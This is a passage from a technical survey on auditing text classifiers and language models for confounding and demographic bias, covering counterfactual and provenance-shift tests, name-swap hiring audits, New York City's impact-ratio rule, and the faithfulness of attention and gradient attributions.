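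The CausaLM experiments include three classifiers for each concept, which allows a small test of ranking. CausaLM put eight of the nine pairs of classifiers in the right order, missing only the pair with the smallest effects of race. The raw gap got six of the nine right. INLP got all six of its pairs right even though it greatly overstated every effect. For gender, it overstated all three effects by about the same amount, 0.22 to 0.23. For race, it overstated the largest effect much less than the other two, so its estimates rose only from 0.591 to 0.650 while the true effects rose from 0.014 to 0.345. All these classifiers used the same BERT. When estimates are this close, a slightly larger overstatement for one candidate with a different architecture could easily reverse the ranking.

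### When is an internal estimate still useful?

An internal method suits a developer who also wants to remove the concept, because the same altered representation can be used both to estimate the concept's effect and to remove it. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on data with the stronger correlations and tested them on data without those correlations. Removing gender from the representation raised accuracy from 92.4% to 97.1%, and removing the topic of films raised it from 58.4% to 74.2%. The developer can then use the estimated effect to judge roughly how much predictions will change if the new classifier replaces the old one.

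The developer can check the removal without any counterfactual texts. In these experiments, a classifier predicted gender from the altered representation only slightly better than chance, while accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Feder and colleagues warn that such a classifier may fail even though the representation still contains the information. The removal may also have affected confounders that nobody checked.

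Internal estimates can also help with concepts that are difficult to rewrite. A doctor's wordy style may influence a model that reads clinical notes, but replacing the long words could also change the medical content. Similarly, a film review cannot be turned into a kettle review without changing more than the topic. CausaLM estimated that the film topic had an effect of 0.207 on film reviews and 0.140 on electronics reviews, which is a plausible order. When Feder and colleagues added a second control topic, the estimate for film reviews fell to 0.190, so the first figure probably included some confounding. They could not measure how much confounding remained because they had no counterfactual reviews to compare against.

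## What have audits that compare models for confounding bias found?

How an audit ranks models can depend on what the auditor counts as a good result. For example, Toker and colleagues measured how strongly five models react to each concept in a CV, using reference pairs from LIBERTy, the benchmark whose texts follow from known equations. For each pair, they added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three labels, and then they averaged these sums. A score of 2 would mean that changing the concept always moved all the probability from one label to another. They also used the equations to calculate how much each concept changes the simulated label itself, which for gender is 0.369.

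| Model | Gender score | Distance from 0.369 | Gender score divided by education score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.432 | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| T5 | 0.398 | 0.029 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.361 | 0.008 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.283 | 0.086 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.208 | 0.161 | 0.31 |

An auditor would choose GPT-4o to minimize the reaction to gender, but Qwen-2.5 to match the simulated data, where GPT-4o ranks last. The final column adjusts for some models reacting weakly to everything. On that measure, DeBERTa rises from last place to second, and Llama-3.1 drops from second place to last.

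### Which effect is legitimate?

The auditor has to decide which effects of gender count as bias before choosing a score. Gender influences LIBERTy's CV labels only through mediators such as education. An employer who thinks it fair to score a doctorate above a bachelor's degree, even if more of the men have doctorates, would accept the total effect of 0.369 and object only to a direct effect. Another may consider the difference in education itself unjust and want a smaller total effect.

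The scores cannot show whether a model has a direct bias, because the mediators change along with gender in the reference texts. A classifier that ignored gender and judged education and experience perfectly would score 0.369, but so could one that gave men a bonus and gave too little weight to education.

Matching the true effect of one concept is also weak evidence that a model has learned the right process. Qwen-2.5 labelled only 49% of the CVs correctly, compared with 66% for DeBERTa and 70% for T5. Averaged over all eight CV concepts, DeBERTa's scores differ from the true effects by 0.18 and Qwen-2.5's by 0.22. Toker and colleagues judge Qwen-2.5 the best of the three trained models at reflecting the causal structure. It clearly is on the workplace-violence data, where its average distance from the true effects is 0.10, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa.

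They attribute the low scores of Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o on demographic concepts to post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training on large amounts of text. The CV results give this only limited support. GPT-4o reacted about as weakly to certificates (0.227) and volunteering (0.251) as to gender. On the workplace-violence data, it was the most sensitive of the five models to race, scoring 0.724 where the true effect was 0.484. The CV prompt also told GPT-4o to use demographic information along with professional details, which an ordinary screening tool is unlikely to do.

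Llama-3.1's scores on the workplace-violence data are also oddly similar, lying between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts although the true effects range from 0.484 to 1.271. The model is probably reacting to something all the changes have in common, which could be the wording, since GPT-4o wrote each reference text anew. If so, these scores are weak evidence of how Llama-3.1 treats gender or race.

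### Testing for confounding without counterfactual texts

A developer can also look for confounding bias by changing which texts are in the test set. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, do this for data from two sources, such as two hospitals or two recruitment agencies. They call a change in the association between source and label a provenance shift. A classifier that has learned to recognise the source will do well until that association changes, and then do badly. The test is model-agnostic, and the developer can reuse the same test sets for every candidate model.

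Let Z be the source (0 or 1) and let Y = 1 mean that an applicant is qualified. The shift parameter is

log α = log [P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)]

Tan and colleagues trained every classifier at log α = −0.6, a ratio of about 1 to 4. They used equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and equal numbers from each source, so about 20% of the texts from source 1 were positive and about 80% of those from source 0. They then built test sets with log α between −1 and 1. At 0 the label is independent of the source, and at 0.6 the association is the reverse of the one in training.

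Suppose classifier A correctly labels 80% of résumés, whichever agency they come from, while classifier B correctly labels 95% of the résumés that have their agency's usual label and 40% of the others.

| Test set | Résumés with the agency's usual label | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same association as in training | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| No association | 50% | 80% | 68% |
| Reversed association | 20% | 80% | 51% |

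A developer who tested only on data like the training data would choose B. Tan and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of texts the model handles worst. This measure can reveal that a model with good average accuracy does poorly on one group. In the invented example, accuracy is the same for both agencies, so the worst-group accuracy across agencies equals the overall accuracy.

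The real data were clinical notes labelled for drug abuse, hospital notes labelled for the patient's death, and online posts labelled for hate speech. When the association was reversed in the test data, classifiers trained in the usual way had worst-group accuracies of 0.83, 0.37 and 0.51 respectively, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. Using a model saved earlier in training did not help, because accuracy on the reversed data never came close to accuracy on data like the training data.

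Tan and colleagues also compared five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A run's worst-group accuracy on data like the training data was a poor predictor of its accuracy after the shift. The shift parameter was a much better predictor, and its linear fit to worst-group accuracy had an R² of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the three datasets.

This fit is partly a result of the method. Resampling changes the proportions of the different kinds of text but not how a fixed classifier handles each kind, so its accuracy has to change smoothly with the proportions. Once someone has measured the slope of a classifier's line, a developer can use the shift parameter to predict how much accuracy that classifier will lose as the data change. But the developer can't use it to predict which of two untested classifiers has the flatter slope without testing both.

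The same test can compare ways of training a model. Tan and colleagues tried 17 alternatives to ordinary training, and the two simplest did best. Both resample the training texts, by repeating or discarding some until the source no longer predicts the label. Their worst-group accuracies on the reversed data averaged 0.64 and 0.65, compared with 0.57 for ordinary training. Two versions of adversarial training, which CausaLM uses to hide gender, averaged 0.56 and 0.57. Resampling was also among the best methods when the confounder was race, the patient's sex or the genre of the text instead of the source.

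### What does a fall in accuracy prove?

Tan and colleagues connect their test to counterfactual texts through a property called counterfactual invariance. A model f has this property if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for any two sources z and z′, where X(z) is the text as it would have been if it had come from source z. In other words, the source has no effect on the model's output for any text. They prove that the average error of such a model stays the same however the association between source and label changes, provided that each label remains equally common overall. If a classifier's average error does change, then under the theorem's assumptions it must be responding to the source.

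A classifier can pass the shift test and still treat résumés differently by agency. If it took 0.01 off the score of every résumé from one agency, that might never change a decision, and its accuracy would then be the same in every test set. Comparing scores within résumé pairs would reveal the deduction.

The theorem covers two situations. In the first, the label influences the text, as a disease influences what a patient writes about it. In the second, the text determines the label, but changing the source must not change the label, and the text must carry no information about the label beyond the source and the parts of the text that the source does not affect. Gender in LIBERTy's CVs breaks the condition on the label, because changing an applicant's gender can change their education and therefore the label. The theorem therefore fits layout or formatting that differs between agencies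 better than it fits gender that acts through mediators such as education.

The developer also needs to know the source of every text in the test. Tan and colleagues used only two sources and two labels, and trained with the association in only one direction. They warn that an unrecorded factor that influences both source and label can change what a classifier should be trained to ignore. The test also treats the labels as correct, which is a problem for hiring. If the labels are past decisions that favoured men, a classifier that copies this preference will look accurate.

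### Do language models treat names differently?

Most recent audits of language models change only the applicant's name or a stated race and gender in the text. The results of three audits from 2026 seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues, whose results for gender appeared above, also gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a typically White or typically Black name. The models answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. The table gives the difference in the share of yes answers, in percentage points, for five of the models.

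| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White applicants. Its gap was larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. All thirteen later models either showed no clear difference or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training reversed the bias, but they tested only one model from 2023, so the result may be partly due to quirks of that model. Release date is clearly not the only factor, since Llama-3.3-70B, released four months after Llama-3.1-8B, had a gap of only 0.16 points.

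Models that favoured Black applicants also tended to favour women. However, Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant difference by race but had the largest gender gap, 5.80 points in favour of women.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable difference between groups of applicants in newer models. They took 12 applications each for jobs, loans and urgent medical care, and paired each one with 40 names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, and ranked applications in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups of applicants remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Job applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092).

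Vohra and Ravikiran tested what their method could detect by adding artificial disparities to the medical rankings. They recovered a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero. The audit could therefore have missed a small bias in the medical rankings, though it would have caught a large one.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested models on descriptions of patients in pain. Each description appeared with eight identities, combining four races and two sexes, which were either stated or conveyed through a name. Young and Matthews compared each identity with a White man, using the same case and random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. In their larger study of 24 configurations of 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant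 after correction for multiple comparisons. Every difference in rated pain was reliably smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

The three audits disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gao and colleagues had enough pairs to detect gaps of well under one percentage point. Young and Matthews' smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 points in how often a model recommended opioids, so its result is compatible with a gap of 1 or 3 points. The gaps are also in a similar direction, since the few differences that remained significant after correction within a single model in Young and Matthews' audit favoured Black patients. If recent models are biased at all, they seem to slightly favour Black applicants and patients.

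The two hiring audits still partly disagree. In Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no test, the gap between Black and White job applicants was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. That interval does not include the gaps of about one point that Gao and colleagues found in several models. Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, took part in both audits, so the difference could come from the choice of models. The number of applications may also matter, because a name can only change a decision that is already close, and 12 applications contain fewer close decisions than 6,006 job postings.

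### Can these audits rank the models?

Audits can distinguish the models with the most different results, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, which are more than five points apart in Gao and colleagues' test of race. Differences among current models are much harder to establish. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings of job applicants, the estimated advantage of Black names ranges from −0.01 standard deviations for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +0.07 for GPT-5.6 Terra. If we treat the two estimates as independent, this difference is significant at the 5% level on its own, but not after correcting for the ten pairs of models.

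Young and Matthews found that the recommended treatment varied far more between models than between patients. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital choosing among these models would have more reason to compare those rates than the small differences between patients.

Ranking the models by how often their answers change would again require a baseline for each model, measured by rerunning the same prompt. In an earlier audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers across five commercial models. They also cite a study in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their clinical decisions when researchers reran the same prompt.

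The format of the question also matters. When Vohra and Ravikiran's models ranked four identical applications with different names, they gave all four the same rank every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of fairness towards any group. For the main ranking test, the researchers therefore mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. In this test, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference was too uncertain to be sure which effect was larger.

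*Beyond the Name* (2026) reports a more serious problem with forced choices between résumés. Across 41,717 comparisons by nine models, this format produced a ratio of 0.39 between different groups' selection rates. The format and the order of the résumés caused this disparity, not real bias.

Even a carefully designed audit can reintroduce confounding. When Vohra and Ravikiran repeated their hiring test with reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 lower than White applicants. The schedule had accidentally given the Black names weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones given White names averaged 3.39. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

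### What a change of name leaves out

A model could treat all names alike and still respond to other demographic signs in a résumé, which an audit that changes only the name would miss. The résumés in *Beyond the Name* had no names, and the languages an applicant spoke were the same in every version, yet demographic information could still be recovered from the rest of the text at an overall rate of 0.757.

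*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares four ways of telling a model about its user: a first name, dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit description. According to Young and Matthews' summary, the cues' effects on the models' responses only partly overlapped, so the size and even the direction of a bias depended on the cue. A developer should therefore rank models using the cues that the résumés in question contain, preferably more than one kind.

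An audit's results also depend on the comparison text. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares résumés that carry a name with the same résumés without one. One Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé carried a name, whether a man's or a woman's, and a Claude model rated a well-qualified applicant higher when it carried either. Both models were responding to the presence of a name, much as Laya responded to an extra line in a CV, so comparing the man's version directly with the woman's is better here too.

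### What New York City's bias audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to have an independent auditor test automated hiring tools before using them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most selected group:

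impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In DCWP's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Halving all of a tool's scores would not change these shares, so this method avoids one difficulty in comparing models.

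An audit is valid for one year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. DCWP's guide to Local Law 144, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law does not require an employer to take any specific action if the ratio is low, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The impact ratio compares different people, so it does not measure the causal effect of gender on the tool's output. It can miss a direct bias, as the two hypothetical classifiers from earlier show. Model A ignored gender and model B added 0.10 to every man's score. 80% of the men and 30% of the women had relevant experience, and both models score every experienced applicant above every inexperienced one. If equal numbers of men and women apply and the employer interviews the top 55%, either model will select 80% of the men and 30% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.38 for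 both, although only B has a direct bias.

A biased tool can also have a perfect ratio. Suppose a tool selects every qualified man but rejects one in five qualified women because of their gender. If 48% of the men and 60% of the women are qualified, it selects 48% of each group and the ratio is 1.00.

The impact ratio does not reliably measure the total effect of gender either, because it depends on who applied and where. The rule allows auditors to combine data from several employers, which can introduce a confounder. Suppose one employer has 800 male and 200 female applicants, and the tool selects 60% of each group. Another has 200 men and 800 women, and the tool selects 20% of each. The ratio is 1.00 at both employers. In the combined data, the tool selects 52% of the men and 28% of the women, a ratio of 0.54.

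Small groups also make the ratio unstable. In DCWP's example, the tool selected 18 of 41 Native American applicants, for a ratio of 0.85. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. DCWP has set no specific requirement for statistical significance and lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

The ratio is still useful because the law covers disparate impact, which means that a tool's results are worse for one group, whatever the reason. An employer whose tool selects 80% of men and 30% of women has cause to investigate even if the tool ignores gender. But a developer cannot use the ratio to find out which of several models responds to gender, and cannot rank models fairly by ratios from different pools of applicants.

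*Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the New York State Comptroller found enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no planned changes to the rules on hiring tools, though it lists some to other parts of the chapter that contains them.

The rules allow a causal test. The required calculations are a minimum, so an auditor can add results from résumé pairs. An auditor may also use test data when there are too few real applications for a statistically significant audit, and DCWP's guide sets no requirements for creating these data. If the test data consisted of matched pairs, the men and women would have the same experience, so an impact ratio below 1 for women would reflect the tool's response to the change of gender and to any unintended differences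 between the two versions of each résumé.

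## When are attention and gradient attributions the better choice?

An audit of names or stated genders starts from a concept the auditor has chosen. A developer may instead have no concept in mind and want to know which words in a particular résumé raised its score, or which part of the network responded to them. With access to the network, the developer can read its attention weights or compute gradients to score every word in one run or a few. Researchers have debated since 2019 whether these scores are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the output depended on.

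### What attention weights and gradients measure

Most of the models in that argument were LSTMs, an older kind of network that goes through a text word by word. An LSTM computes a vector hₜ for each position t, and this vector also carries information about the surrounding words. The attention layer scores every vector, turns the scores into positive weights αₜ that sum to one, and takes the weighted average:

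h = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

The last layer computes the prediction from h alone. If "captain" has a weight of 0.40 and "netball" 0.05, the vector at "captain" counts eight times as much in the average. But the weights are never negative, so the developer cannot tell from them whether a word raised or lowered the score. A vector with a large weight can also make little difference to the prediction if its contents hardly affect the last layer's output. Transformers repeat the averaging in many layers, each with several parallel sets of weights called heads, so the developer must also decide which weights to look at.

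A gradient attribution starts from the slope of the model's output with respect to each number in a word's vector. The vector has several hundred numbers, so the developer has to combine their slopes into one score. One option is the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared slopes), and another is the mean. For slopes of 3 and −3, the norm is 4.2 and the mean is 0, so the choice can determine whether a word looks important. A third option, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the vector and adds up the products.

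### How integrated gradients works

Gradient times input can assign features more total credit than the change in output it is meant to explain. For example, a model might compute f = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is 1 if a résumé shows experience and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if it shows a degree and 0 otherwise. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output from 0 to 1. The slope for x₁ is x₂ and the slope for x₂ is x₁, so both slopes are 1 at (1, 1). Gradient times input therefore gives each feature a credit of 1, for a total of 2, although the output changed by only 1.

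Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the line travelled. In the example both features equal α along the line, so each slope is also α and averages 0.5. Each feature gets an attribution of 0.5, and the two attributions sum to the change in output. This property, called completeness, holds for nearly any network and any baseline.

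In practice, a program averages the slopes at a limited number of points. With m evenly spaced points ending at the input, each feature in the example gets (m + 1)/(2m), which is 1 for one point, 0.55 for ten and 0.505 for a hundred. With a single point and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients equals gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 runs of the network are usually needed.

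Averaging along the line also helps if the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, as if x had no influence, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 correctly attributes the full increase of 1 to x. A classifier that is already almost certain about a résumé may have levelled off in the same way.

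Completeness does not determine how to divide the total among the inputs. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole line between those points. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, give 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. For text, the user also has to choose a baseline, which may be a vector of zeros or the vector of a placeholder token, and the points between the baseline and a real word's vector do not correspond to any word.

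### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with gradients using Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For an LSTM on film reviews, τ was about 0.44, so the rankings agreed on roughly 72% of pairs. For posts about baseball and hockey, τ was only 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. Agreement between attention and the effect of deleting each word was similarly weak.

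Agreement was much higher in a simpler model that processes each word separately, with τ at 0.67 for film reviews and at least 0.75 for the sports posts. It was probably lower in the LSTM because the LSTM's vector at "waste" also holds information about neighbouring words, so the weight on that vector reflects the passage more than the word.

Their second test changed only the attention weights. For one negative film review, the trained model gave a large weight to "waste" and returned 0.01, meaning the review was almost certainly negative. Jain and Wallace found very different weights, which emphasized "was", that also returned 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They concluded that highlighting "waste" to explain the prediction is misleading, since the model would have returned the same answer with the emphasis elsewhere.

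In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients but not their second test, which replaced a model's attention weights while preserving its output. A model learns its attention layer together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each review, without requiring that any trained model could produce them. An average film review has 179 tokens, so they could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

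They ran four tests of their own. One gave every word the same attention weight, to see whether attention mattered to the model's performance. It hardly mattered on two news datasets and one dataset of short film-review sentences. On business and world news, for example, F1 (an accuracy measure) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Rearranging the weights in such a model proves little, because its performance hardly depends on them.

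Another test retrained the same model from eight random starting points. On hospital notes labelled for diabetes, the attention weights for patients without the disease varied widely between runs, so the large differences that Jain and Wallace produced were less remarkable there.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to match the first model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, though the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search without changing the predictions. On film reviews, the two models' predictions differed by 0.014 on average, while their weights differed by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.693.

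Finally, they took the weights from each model and fixed them in a simple network that processes each word without its context. The table gives the resulting F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
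| Second model with different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights that network learned itself, and on three of the four tasks the second model's weights were far worse. The original attention is therefore not arbitrary. But this is stronger evidence that the highly weighted words are useful for the task than that the LSTM relied on them. "Waste", for example, is a useful word for any classifier of film reviews, but a developer debugging one classifier needs to know whether that classifier used it.

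The second model is a different model, so its attention weights do not refute the first model's either. They do show that a model's predictions only weakly constrain its attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones. They say their results should give pause to anyone hoping to read the one faithful explanation from attention, which is close to the other paper's position.

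*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) weakened the first part of Jain and Wallace's case against attention. It repeated their comparison on a transformer and found little agreement between any of the methods, including those that do not use attention. Disagreement with gradients is therefore a poor reason to reject attention in particular, and a better test would compare the methods against an independent standard.

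### Tests against a standard

One way to test an explanation method is to hide the words it ranks highest. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, masked 10% of each text's words, then 20% and so on, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how fast a classifier's performance fell. The table gives the area under the performance curve for BERT, so lower is better. Occlusion blanks one word at a time and records the change in the output.

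| Method | Sentence pairs | Tweets | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, length | 37.1 | 37.0 | 50.2 |
| Gradient, length | 38.0 | 39.3 | 49.1 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 42.2 | 59.0 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 52.2 | 69.0 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 57.0 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| Random scores | 56.1 | 56.5 | 49.3 |

On the two tasks with short texts, the gradient methods that use vector length did best. They also did best for an LSTM and for a convolutional network, which looks at a few neighbouring words at a time. They scored between 31 and 39 on these tasks, where lower is better, while LIME and occlusion scored between 48 and 66. But on film reviews, no method clearly beat random scores for BERT. The reviews average 835 tokens, more than BERT can take in at once, and hiding or blanking a few words rarely changes the prediction when a review repeats the same opinion many times.

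Atanasova and colleagues also averaged faithfulness with other properties, such as agreement with the words people had marked as important. On this average, a gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of task and architecture, and LIME came first in two. The average is less useful for debugging, because a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on the wrong words should not agree with the words people marked.

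When masking is used to test attributions, performance may fall simply because a text with half its words hidden is unlike anything in the training data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by creating examples whose important tokens were known. They made up tokens that occurred nowhere in their data, inserted them into copies of real texts, and set the labels of those copies according to the tokens. The copies enlarged the training data by 20%.

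They planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, the token determines the label only if another token is also present, and in the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. Two checks confirmed that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. Classifiers trained on the mixed data correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing the shortcut, while those trained only on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing.

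Bastings and colleagues then counted how many of the planted tokens each method put at the top of its ranking. These are averages of their results over three datasets and three kinds of shortcut:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants of each text | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |

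The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its skip connections. Integrated gradients, which has the strongest theoretical basis, found only two thirds of the tokens in BERT. With a baseline of zeros instead of BERT's mask token, it did no better than gradient times input, no matter how many points it averaged.

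Small choices mattered as much as the method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradients instead of taking their length cut the precision of the plain gradient from 0.98 to 0.42. This fits the masking results, where the mean version of gradient times input in the first table also did badly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues used a sum instead of a mean for gradient times input, which ranks words in exactly the same order because the two differ only by a constant factor, and it too did badly on BERT. The two studies disagree on LSTMs, where gradient times input was among the weaker methods in the masking test but found 82% of the planted tokens.

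Like an attention weight, the length of a gradient is never negative, so it can show a developer that a word mattered but not in which direction it pushed the prediction. In one short film review that mentions "eastwood", BERT's gradient length gave this word the highest score, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that BERT relied on actors' names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method. Bastings and colleagues used one training run per classifier, and neither they nor Atanasova and colleagues tested attention weights.

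### Which findings hold for large language models?

Attention still does poorly in tests on current kinds of model. *Attention rollout* combines the weights of all layers to trace each word's path to the output. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared it with integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by removing the top-ranked tokens in one test and restoring them in another. A larger difference between the two results is better. The difference was 14.6 for integrated gradients and 2.5 for rollout on a set of known facts, 61.6 and 28.9 on questions about a passage, and 11.1 and 7.1 on film reviews.

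The plain gradient no longer performs best. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) took 60 cases in which a language model had made a mistake and masked the highest-ranked tokens until the mistake disappeared. With the gradient's ranking, this took 3.7 tokens on average and worked in 96.7% of cases. With two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's score backwards and divides it among the inputs of each layer, it took 2.0 and 1.7 tokens and always worked. In one case, the model had to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, and LRP showed more precisely than the gradient which instruction the model had broken.

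Sundararajan and colleagues showed that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that return the same output for every input. Part of an LRP score may therefore reflect the network's implementation rather than the function it computes.

Some of the differences in such tests may come from the scoring. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a popular test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution and checks how far the output moves. A method that gave every word 0.9 would keep 90% of the text and do well, although it had identified nothing. Their correction raises all the scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the m words:

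(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

For example, with α = 0.5, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 become 0.90 and 0.50, and the expected share rises from 53% to 70%. With this correction, no method was consistently best on Llama and Mistral models when the test kept the important words. When the test removed those words, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well. Attention may therefore be more useful as part of a method than as an explanation by itself.

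Long answers add a difficulty that classifiers don't have, because a language model's conclusion depends on the steps it has already written as well as on the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through these steps. Adding this tracing to five existing attribution methods made them more faithful in all 40 tests on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models.

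The warning about raw attention has therefore held up, as has the finding that the best method depends on the model and the details. The advice to use the length of the gradient is well supported only for BERT. All four comparisons rely on removing parts of the text, so testing with planted shortcuts in a large language model would be a valuable check.

### When an attribution is preferable to a counterfactual text

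Attention and gradient attributions suit a developer who has chosen one model and has access to its internals. Providers of closed models do not expose gradients or attention through their interfaces, as Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. A developer still choosing between models could not compare their attribution scores, because the scores depend on how each network represents its input.

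The developer's question should also be about particular words. If a résumé gets an unexpectedly low score, the developer may want to know which line to look at, and a word-level attribution shows this directly. Comparing two résumés that differ in gender would only show whether gender was responsible.

Searching for shortcuts with attributions is most useful when the developer has no list of concepts to test. Few developers would think to write counterfactual texts for "Posting", the word that helped the newsgroup classifier in LIME's original paper tell atheism from Christianity. If a recruitment agency's footer keeps appearing among the top-ranked words of many résumés, the developer has found a possible shortcut without having to guess it beforehand. The search works mainly for shortcuts that consist of words. Bastings and colleagues doubt that anyone would spot even a simple grammatical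 rule from a dozen highlighted words, and they note that attributions do not show how features interact. It would be just as hard to detect that a classifier relied on sentence length.

Questions about internal components leave the developer little choice, because inputs and outputs alone cannot answer them. Calderon and Reichart found that developers ask such questions much more often than other users of explanations. Gradients are a fast way to start. Suppose a developer has a woman's résumé and its counterfactual and wants to know which attention heads pass on the difference in gender. The direct method, called patching, runs the woman's résumé while replacing one head's output a with its value a′ from the man's résumé, then repeats this for every head. The standard small BERT has 144 heads, so this takes 144 runs. A gradient gives an approximation for all of them from one backward pass:

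effect of replacing a ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

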